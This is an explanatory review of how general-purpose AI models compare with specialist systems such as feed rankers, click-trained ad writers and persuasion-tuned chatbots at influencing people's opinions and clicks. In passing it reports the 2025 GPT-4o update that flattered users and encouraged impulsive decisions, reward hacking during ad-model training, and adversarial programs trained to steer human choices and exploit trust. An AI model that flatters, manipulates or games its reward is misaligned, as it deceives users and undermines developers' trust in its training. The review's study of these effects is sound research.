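# Do general-purpose AI models match specialist systems at influencing people?

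## What counts as a specialist system, and how is influence measured?

Artificial intelligence influences people through many kinds of software. Social media platforms use it to choose which posts each user sees, advertisers use it to write and place advertisements, and companion apps use it to keep users chatting. Researchers have also written programs that bargain over goods and prices. For a long time, each of these jobs had its own software. That division is less clear now that developers train large language models, which are programs that produce text, for many tasks at once. The same chatbot can plan a holiday, draft a contract and argue about immigration. In experiments, such chatbots have changed people's opinions and struck deals, although nobody built them for either purpose.

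Whether general-purpose models can influence people as well as specialist systems do matters for safety. If this ability grows with general ability, every new leading model needs testing for it. But a small model trained by someone with the right data may deserve more attention if the ability comes mainly from narrow training.

A general-purpose model is a large language model trained for many tasks but not trained further for a particular kind of influence. A specialist system is built or trained to optimise one measured outcome, such as clicks, time spent, opinion change or the value of a deal. Many specialist systems now start out as general-purpose models, so the difference is often the further training.

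### From language model to specialist

A language model predicts text. For example, after the words "Come visit the bookstore", it gives "today" a high probability and "yesterday" a low one. It learns to do this in pre-training, from an enormous body of writing. Post-training is whatever developers do afterwards to shape how the model behaves. It can make a model answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company usually post-trains ChatGPT by first training the model on ideal responses, then having it write its own responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

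Training on ideal responses is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. Meta built its first ad-writing tool this way, by training a model on rewritten advertisements. The model then reworded a bookstore's slogan in the same style. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach naive. The examples show what a tidy advertisement looks like, but they don't include data on which advertisements people clicked.

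A reward model supplies that record. It scores candidate outputs by predicted success, so it gives the higher score to whichever of two bookstore slogans it predicts more people will click. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on advertisements that had run in several wordings with the same picture and target audience, and marked the wording with more clicks per view as the winner. They used the standard Bradley–Terry approach, in which the predicted probability that text A beats text B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r(A) and r(B) are the model's scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded winners.

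Developers can use a reward model to retrain a language model or to filter its output. Meta retrained its ad-writing model, rewarding high-scoring text and penalising text that was too long or too far from what the original model would have written. With filtering, the language model drafts several replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this for the companion app Chai, with a reward model trained on signs such as whether the user sent another message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did it for politics. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion, and used it to pick the most promising of at least twelve drafts at every turn.

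Persuasion post-training is training whose stated aim is to make a model change people's opinions more. With the filtering method, the specialist is a pair of models, one of which may be an off-the-shelf chatbot.

### Four senses of "specialist"

People call a system specialised for at least four reasons, and arguments about specialists often slide from one to another.

One feature of a specialist system is a narrow objective, meaning that it has a single quantity to raise. Another is training on behavioural feedback, which is data on how people responded, rather than on examples of good writing. Some systems also have a purpose-built architecture and can do nothing outside their task. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of one such program with those of people and language models. The program plays a game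 of trading coloured chips, each worth a different private amount to each player. It assigns a probability to every combination of values the other players might hold, rules out the combinations that conflict with each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It contains no language model and learned nothing from human players beforehand.

In the remaining sense, a specialist system controls a delivery channel, deciding what reaches a person and when. The clearest case is a feed-ranking algorithm, which selects and orders the posts a user sees, usually by predicted engagement. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm on the social network X in 2023 added posts from accounts the user did not follow, moved some posts up and hid others, but wrote none itself.

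| System | Narrow objective | Behavioural feedback | Purpose-built architecture | Delivery channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranker | Yes: engagement | Yes: clicks, likes, replies | Yes | Yes |
| Ad-writing model (Meta) | Yes: clicks per view | Yes: past clicks | No: a retrained chatbot | No, though its owner has one |
| Bargaining program | Yes: its own gain | No | Yes | No |
| Persuasion-tuned chatbot | Yes: opinion change | Yes: opinions reported before and after | No | No |
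| Ordinary chatbot | No: many goals at once | Partly: user ratings | No | Increasingly |

A narrow objective is what makes a system a specialist; the other properties often come with it, but none of them is enough alone.

Ordinary chatbots can be hard to classify, because even a modest amount of training on user feedback can move a general-purpose model some way towards specialising in flattery, without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company judged that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes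 favour agreeable answers.

ChatGPT has also become a channel for reaching people. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by October 2026 more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, and its advertising was available in 89 countries. Selling space beside an answer is different from letting advertisers shape the answer, but a company with that audience no longer needs someone else's platform to reach people.

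### Four outcomes, four units

Studies of opinion usually report a percentage-point shift, which is the average difference in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who encountered the persuader and a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate three statements on a political issue before and after a conversation, then compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Because the shift is an average, 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in ten moved from total disagreement to total agreement.

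Percentage points are also commonly used to measure a change in how many people hold a view. Gauthier and colleagues report that people who were switched to X's algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, which means about five or six more people in every hundred. This figure doesn't directly measure how far anyone moved on a scale of agreement.

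Click-through rate is the share of ad views that lead to a click. Jiang and colleagues use it as a stand-in for purchases, the outcome advertisers want, because purchases happen too rarely to give a steady signal. Retention is the share of new users who still use a service a given number of days after joining. Even two measures of engagement in one product can rise by different amounts. At Chai, reward-model filtering lengthened conversations by up to 70%, while retention rose by a little over 30%.

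Surplus is what a bargainer gains from a deal compared with making no deal. In the chip game, it is the value of a player's final chips minus the value of their starting chips, both measured at that player's private prices. A player whose chips rise in value from $10 to $14 has a surplus of $4.

These units can't be converted into one another. Suppose a town council wants a new cycle lane and tries four systems. A chatbot talks to 1,000 residents and raises their average agreement from 50 to 55. An ad-writing model lifts the click-through rate on the council's advertisement from 2% to 3%, or ten more clicks per thousand views. A companion app that occasionally mentions the lane raises its thirty-day retention from 10% to 12%. A bargaining program buys the strip of land for £4,000 less than the most the council would have paid. The ten extra clicks may all come from cyclists who already supported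 the lane, so the advertisement may have changed no opinions. The chatbot may have softened firm opponents who would never click on anything about cycling. The app's users may come back for the company and ignore the lane, and the £4,000 saving changes nobody's view of it. To convert clicks into points of agreement, the council would need to know what the people who clicked thought before and after, which a click-through rate doesn't measure.

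Results in the same unit can also mislead, because a gain may be relative or absolute. Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting models to argue with facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. That is an absolute gain of 2.26 points, or a relative gain of 27%. Meta's click-trained model raised click-through rates by 6.7% in relative terms, roughly from 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The 27% and 6.7% don't show that the prompt was four times as powerful as the training, because both the units and the starting points differ. The 8.34 points measure an effect against no persuasion, while the 3.1% is the click-through rate of another ad-writing model that Meta had already trained for the job.

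The format of the encounter also matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved people about 50% more in conversation than with a single 200-word message. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) concludes from earlier theoretical work that persuasion scores are not comparable between systems that differ in how interactive they are. Ranked feeds, advertisements and ten-minute chats differ greatly in this respect.

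Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Elicitation is the effort, through prompting, tools or training, to bring out the most a model can do. The 2.26 points gained from a better prompt are a small example of elicitation, and a low score may mean that the testers put too little effort into it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" to mean any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the harmful part of this, and it works by bypassing a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject.

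An opinion scale cannot distinguish a person misled into agreement from one convinced by good evidence. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measure both how often an attempt at manipulation works (efficacy) and how often a model makes one (propensity). In nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

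Feed rankers don't fit this scheme well, because they make no arguments. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging, which alters how choices are laid out, and reordering a feed looks closer to nudging. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a wider definition that includes attention, emotional states and relationship-building as well as beliefs. "Influence" is the safer word for comparing a feed with a chatbot, provided each result is reported in its own unit.

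### Three hypotheses

The ability to influence people may be a by-product of general ability. Arguing well takes knowledge, fluency and some grasp of what the other person thinks, and developers improve all of these for other reasons. If this is right, more capable models should influence people more even without being trained to, and the advantage of specialist systems should shrink with each generation of models.

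Persuasive ability may instead come from narrow optimisation. Records of what people clicked or which replies changed their minds hold information that ordinary text lacks, and a system trained on them could outperform a far larger one that wasn't. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this possibility because it affects who would hold persuasive power. If persuasiveness depends on targeted training, small open models that run on a laptop could become strong persuaders, and the owners of the largest models would have no monopoly. The cleanest test is to compare the same model with and without such training.

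The remaining hypothesis is that influence becomes large only when ability or optimisation is combined with a delivery channel. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that participants in experiments volunteer their attention, whereas a campaigner on a doorstep has to win it. If so, a mediocre persuader in a popular feed might have much more influence than a brilliant one without an audience. The three explanations can also hold for different outcomes. For example, a channel should matter less in bargaining, where both sides have already agreed to talk.

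Forecasts about persuasive AI have tended to focus more on when it will arrive than on where it will come from. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considered how such tools might affect society before AI reaches general human-level ability, and expected them to improve gradually, along with defences against them. On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in a post on X (reproduced by Tadepalli) that AI would become "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and added that this might lead to strange outcomes.

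Altman's forecast fits more than one of the hypotheses. Persuasion might be easier than most of what general intelligence requires, so that a general-purpose model masters it along the way, or somebody might master it first by optimising for it directly. Two years later, accidental AI persuasion worried him more than intentional takeover, according to the introduction to his Conversations with Tyler podcast interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

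## How much do feed-ranking algorithms change opinions?

A feed-ranking algorithm can change opinions only through which posts it shows and in what order. Researchers have tested whether it does by altering real users' feeds and then asking about their politics. The effects were mostly small, and in one large experiment they depended on which feed people had before the experiment began.

### How a ranker orders a feed

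X's ranker is the easiest to describe because X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X's May documentation (X, 2026) describes the steps that follow when someone opens the "For You" feed.

The system first gathers candidate posts. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, then searches the rest of the platform for others. For that search, it turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts.

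Next, a model predicts how likely this user is to take each of many actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it, following its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + wₙ × P(actionₙ)

Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few adjustments, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the highest-scoring ones.

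X published the weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of that code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. To show the arithmetic, this example uses three of the roughly sixty predictions the real model makes per post, with hypothetical probabilities.

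| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Weighted sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post from a stranger | 8% | 6% | 0.04% | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.002% | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Article from a newspaper the user follows | 4% | 1% | 0.002% | 0.065 | 0.065 |

The political post's weighted sum is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 5 − 0.0004 × 234, or about 0.246. X multiplies this by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author, which lowers the score to about 0.185, but the post still comes first. The holiday photo is more than twice as likely to get a like, but the political post is six times as likely to get a reply, and replies have ten times the weight of likes. If the chance of a report rose from 0.04% to 0.1%, the political post's score would fall to 0.080 and the photo would lead.

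These weights multiply predictions about what one user will do, not counts of what other people did. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that some commentators misread the weights when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also change over time. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who read the version published in March 2023 as making a reply worth 27 reposts.

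The formula doesn't measure what the user believes. A post that changes someone's mind ranks no higher for it unless the person also reacts to the post. Any political influence is therefore a side effect of ranking posts for engagement, unless the platform's owner adds a preference of their own.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

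Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. In each, the researchers compared participants who switched feeds with those who began on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
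|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues important to Republicans | +4.7 percentage points | +0.9 |
| Calling the Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points | −1.0 |
| Having no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 percentage points | −0.8 |
| Overall index of political attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 |
| Index of partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 standard deviations | 0.00 |

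Positive numbers on the attitudes index mean a move towards conservative views. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. All four attitude changes in the "switched on" column were statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column were. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other party's supporters (affective polarisation).

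*Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a research summary from the University of St.Gallen, suggests that party loyalty may take longer than seven weeks to change. Opinions on a current prosecution or a foreign war are less settled.

The estimates for switching the algorithm on are imprecise because they come from only 1,206 people. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Most of the change appears to be among Republicans and independents, with little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

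The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, algorithmic and chronological. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), while the share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher.

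It isn't clear how much of this tilt came from engagement and how much from X's owner, Elon Musk. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, so engagement is plausibly part of the explanation. But the 2023 experiment tested X's feed as a whole and can't separate the causes.

### Why switching off did so little

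Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose a user sees an activist's post in the algorithmic feed and follows the account. If she later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there because she still follows the account.

The data fit this explanation. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. When the researchers checked participants' chronological feeds after the seven weeks, the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

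But new follows probably don't explain the whole change in attitudes. Only 3.7% of people began following a conservative account because of the switch, while 7.4% lost or failed to form a positive view of Ukraine's president. Posts that the algorithm inserted directly must have caused some of the change, unless the few new follows affected many people other than those who made them. The figures on follows also cover only the 556 people in this group who shared their account names.

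A more basic objection is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than other participants, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still make these people respond differently. The effect of switching on the algorithm is therefore well supported for the quarter of participants who had opted out of it, but less certain for everyone else.

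The follow mechanism may also explain why X's results differ from those of two large experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to chronological ones. The trial had around 40,000 volunteers, according to ABS-CBN News' *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*. People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

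The other experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but cut by about a third the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including affective polarisation, views of the candidates and belief in false claims.

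The chronological-feed experiment tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off, though many people read its result as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics. Its participants had already used Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms, which may have influenced which accounts and pages they followed. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no effect, even though switching it on changed opinions.

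Experiments in which people left Facebook also fit this explanation, because leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In a similar experiment in 2020, leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect was not significant at the threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

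This explanation is plausible but unproven. X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, its users and the amount of politics on it, and any of these might explain the different results. If following accounts is the main reason, Facebook's algorithm should have changed the attitudes of people new to it, but neither Meta experiment could test that.

Another limitation of all these experiments is that they change one reader's feed while everyone else keeps writing for the usual algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may influence attitudes indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of posts and so changing what people write. A politician who learns that insults reach more people may insult more often. Readers of the chronological feed will see those insults too, so comparing them with readers of the ranked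 feed can't detect this effect.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's experiment measured the effect of the whole algorithm. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a more targeted test by changing the position of only one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted people's X feeds and reordered them within about three seconds.

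A large language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension classified a post as hostile if it had at least four. By this test, about a tenth of an average participant's feed was hostile before the experiment.

The researchers recruited US Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study. In one experiment, they left feeds unchanged for three days, then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group for a week. This cut the group's exposure to those posts by 91% compared with its control group. In a parallel experiment, they added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

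Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more finished 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that changes of this size match about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

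The effects on mood were clearer. In short surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Neither difference remained in the survey after the experiment. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X.

This result is compatible with the finding that X's whole algorithm had no effect on polarisation over seven weeks, because the interventions were very different. Switching the algorithm on added entertainment, posts from activists and popular posts of every sort, and modestly increased political content. The extension moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility. A ranker can therefore influence feelings towards the other party even if X's algorithm does not do so on average.

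In the study, X's engagement ranking produced the control feed, and a general-purpose language model then reordered it for a different purpose. The reordering measurably shifted people's feelings, even though the model's instructions came from research on threats to democracy rather than from records of which posts had changed feelings before. But the extension still depended on X's specialist ranker to gather the posts and on X's audience to read them.

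Changing the order of posts did not significantly affect how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted content. Piccardi and colleagues say a larger study might find an effect, but that it would probably be small. If so, a platform could raise or lower partisan hostility at little commercial cost.

### Systems trained to steer people

X's feed-ranking algorithm changes people's opinions without measuring those opinions. A system designed to steer people would instead be trained to get them to make a particular choice. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built several such systems and tested them on people playing simple games online.

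The researchers first trained a small neural network on records of people playing each game normally, so that it could predict a player's next choice. They then trained a second program, which they called the adversary, to influence this simulated player. The adversary received a reward whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Training needed far more rounds than human volunteers could supply, so the adversary played with real people only after its training was finished.

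In one game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a smiling face if they won a penny. The researchers picked one square as the target. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target.

The adversary tended to place rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. For example, if the target was on the left and a player usually went left after losing on the right, the adversary could put a reward on the right at that moment, and the player would probably miss it. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest.

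Another game is closer to a feed, because the program controlled only the order of events. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program couldn't change how many of each shape appeared, and had no information about the individual player. Rearranging the sequence raised the average number of mistakes over 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7.

The last game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it. The researchers tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to return. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. A version trained with the same method to equalise earnings produced a smaller gap between the two sides.

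These results are good evidence that narrow training can produce influence without general ability. The adversaries had no language and no knowledge of the world, but they needed data about the right kind of player. In the game with two squares, an adversary trained against simulated people got them to choose the target 76% of the time. One trained against a standard learning algorithm got the same simulated people to choose it only 58% of the time. *Attractor Inversion*, a later paper by George, Iyer and colleagues on similar adversaries, found that just four internal units was the best network size for modelling players' choices.

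The games don't show that such a system could change a political opinion. Players had no prior reason to prefer the left square, but people often have reasons and loyalties behind their views on immigration or a war. The adversary also controlled every reward in the game, while a social media platform competes with friends, work and other news.

X's published ranker scores each post separately, by the reactions it is likely to get, whereas these adversaries learn from the result of a whole game and so can give up money early to gain more later. A platform that recorded users' opinions over time could train a ranker in a similar way, since it already controls the sequence of posts. X now predicts, among other actions, whether a user will follow a post's author, and such follows seem to be why the political effects in 2023 lasted.

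### Language models inside the ranker

By 2026, X said that it ranked its feed with a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, and that its engineers had adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model released by Musk's company xAI. X also says it has removed every hand-written rule about which features of a post make it relevant. The model learns this from users' histories of likes, replies, shares and other actions.

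X's ranker uses a language model's design, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it predicts what a user will do with a post rather than words, as Grok-1 does. Separate software in X's code classifies posts by topic and checks them for spam and rule-breaking. This is closer to what the language model did in the browser-extension study, where it read and labelled posts but did not predict engagement.

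Moving from written rules to a trained model makes political bias harder to find by reading the code. Earlier versions of X's algorithm openly favored Musk's posts, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment on the January 2026 release by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. In the newer system, a preference could come from patterns in the training data. For example, if insulting posts attract more replies, the model can learn to rank them highly without a rule that mentions insults.

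John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that X's January release was a "redacted" version of its feed-ranking algorithm. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the ranking weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. Researchers should therefore be able to give it matched left-wing and right-wing posts and compare the scores. The results will apply to users' feeds only if X runs the same model on its site.

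## What do ad targeting and click-trained ad text add?

Advertising on Facebook involves choosing who sees an ad, choosing which version each person sees, and writing the versions. Specialised software does much of the choosing, and language models now do some of the writing. There is good evidence that these systems raise clicks, but much less evidence that they change opinions.

### How an auction picks an ad

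According to Social Media Today, advertisers on Facebook use targeting settings to choose who is eligible to see an ad, and an auction then determines which ads those people see. A bookstore, for example, might make only adults who live within ten miles eligible.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes the auction Meta runs each time it can show someone an ad. For each ad aimed at that person, Meta combines the advertiser's bid with the ad's quality and a prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. The ad with the highest total value wins.

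Leaving quality aside, a simplified version of the calculation is:

value of showing the ad = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Suppose the bookstore bids $1 per click and a gym bids $2. If a keen reader has a 3% chance of clicking the bookstore's ad and a 1% chance of clicking the gym's, the ads are worth 3 cents and 2 cents per view, so the bookstore wins with half the bid. For someone with a 4% chance of clicking the gym's ad, that ad is worth 8 cents per view and the gym wins easily.

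This is close to how X ranks posts, except that the formula also includes money. The advertiser's goal also affects who sees the ad. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, an ad meant to get app installations goes to people who are more likely to install the app. Two companies with the same targeting settings but different goals can therefore reach different people.

### Training a model on clicks

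Meta's Text Generation tool suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

AdLlama is the click-trained model that Jiang and colleagues built for this tool. They started with a small version of the general-purpose chatbot Llama 2 Chat, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They first trained it to imitate ads that either a larger language model or contractors had rewritten, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "pose as a question".

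The reward model was then trained on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text. Each ad had at least 2,000 views. Advertisers had written all the texts by hand, before Meta offered them AI suggestions. On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks per view about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chance may explain part of this low score. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and another 3.1%. Over 2,000 views each, they would get about 66 and 62 clicks on average, but chance would typically shift the difference by about 11 clicks. The better text would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge of ad text would often pick the one that got fewer. Pairs with more views or larger differences are more reliable.

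The last step was to retrain the ad-writing model on the reward model's scores, a method called reinforcement learning. The objective was to maximise the average value of:

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the rewrite, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the rewrite. KL(π, π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the model in training (π) gives to possible texts have moved from those of a fixed reference model (π_ref). The length of the rewrite is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and α and β set the size of the two penalties. Training therefore rewards text that the reward model predicts people will click, and penalizes long text and drift from the model's earlier style.

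For example, suppose one rewrite scores 2.0 and another scores 2.3 but is 40 tokens longer. If α is 0.01, the longer text loses an extra 0.4 points and finishes 0.1 points below the shorter one.

Even with the penalties, after enough training the text became repetitive or irrelevant while the reward model's scores kept rising. The language model had probably begun to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version from earlier in training, using a small set of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

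### What the AdLlama trial compared

In the ten-week trial, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation-trained model that preceded it. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group (p = 0.03, meaning that if the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

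An ad with a base click-through rate of 1% would get 1,000 clicks from 100,000 views without the improvement and 1,067 with it. If one in twenty people who clicked bought something, sales would rise from 50 to about 53. That gain is useful to a company that spends heavily on ads, but it is a small change in how people behave.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations than those without it (about 19.9 each, against 16.8), although the number of ads stayed the same. This makes the result harder to interpret, because extra variations give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

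The control model was built from the same Llama 2 chatbot as AdLlama and was also trained to write ads, so the trial measures what click data adds to a specialist model. It doesn't test whether AdLlama writes better ads than a general-purpose model. A leading 2026 model, with no click data but far more general ability, might well outperform AdLlama.

An experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba comes closer to that comparison. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, had Qwen-2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, write titles for a million products. Over two weeks, most of its titles did poorly against human-written ones. The researchers then trained a model on 50,000 pairs of titles, each matching a human-written title with a generated one that had attracted more clicks per view. That model still beat the human titles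 only 42.1% of the time.

They blamed noisy data, because most products had too few views to compare titles reliably. Their improved system imitated a variety of successful titles. It also gave more weight to pairs with a large gain and to pairs in which the same title won in a duplicate test. It raised click-through rates by 1.11% in relative terms over human-written titles. Click data is therefore valuable mainly in large amounts, which favours companies that own a busy platform.

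General-purpose models do better when people judge the ads in a survey. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants preferred AI-written ads based on psychological principles of persuasion to ads by human experts 59.1% of the time. When both were tailored to the reader's personality, the split was 51.1% to 48.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But choosing an ad in a survey is different from clicking on one in a feed, and the people who wrote the competing ads had no click-trained model to help them.

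### When two versions reach different people

Companies often compare ads with an A/B test, which randomly divides users into groups and makes each group eligible for a different version. But the auction still decides which members of each group see the ad, and it may favour different kinds of people for each version. Researchers call this divergent delivery, and it means the test may not compare the texts fairly.

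Suppose students click on a café's ads 4% of the time and pensioners 1% of the time, whatever the wording. If the system shows version A to an audience that is 80% students and version B to one that is 20% students, A's click-through rate will be 3.4% and B's will be 1.6%. Version A will appear more than twice as good, although the wording made no difference.

Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, looked for this problem in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms by comparing each test's audiences on characteristics such as age, location and past activity. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Meta intends its tests to work this way, because advertisers usually want to know how a version will perform with normal delivery.

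Meta's "lift tests" avoid the problem by comparing people who are eligible to see an ad with a randomly chosen control group that isn't. The auction runs the same way for both groups, but Meta removes the ad just before a member of the control group would see it. Across 3,204 lift tests, only 0.16% of the comparisons exceeded the same threshold.

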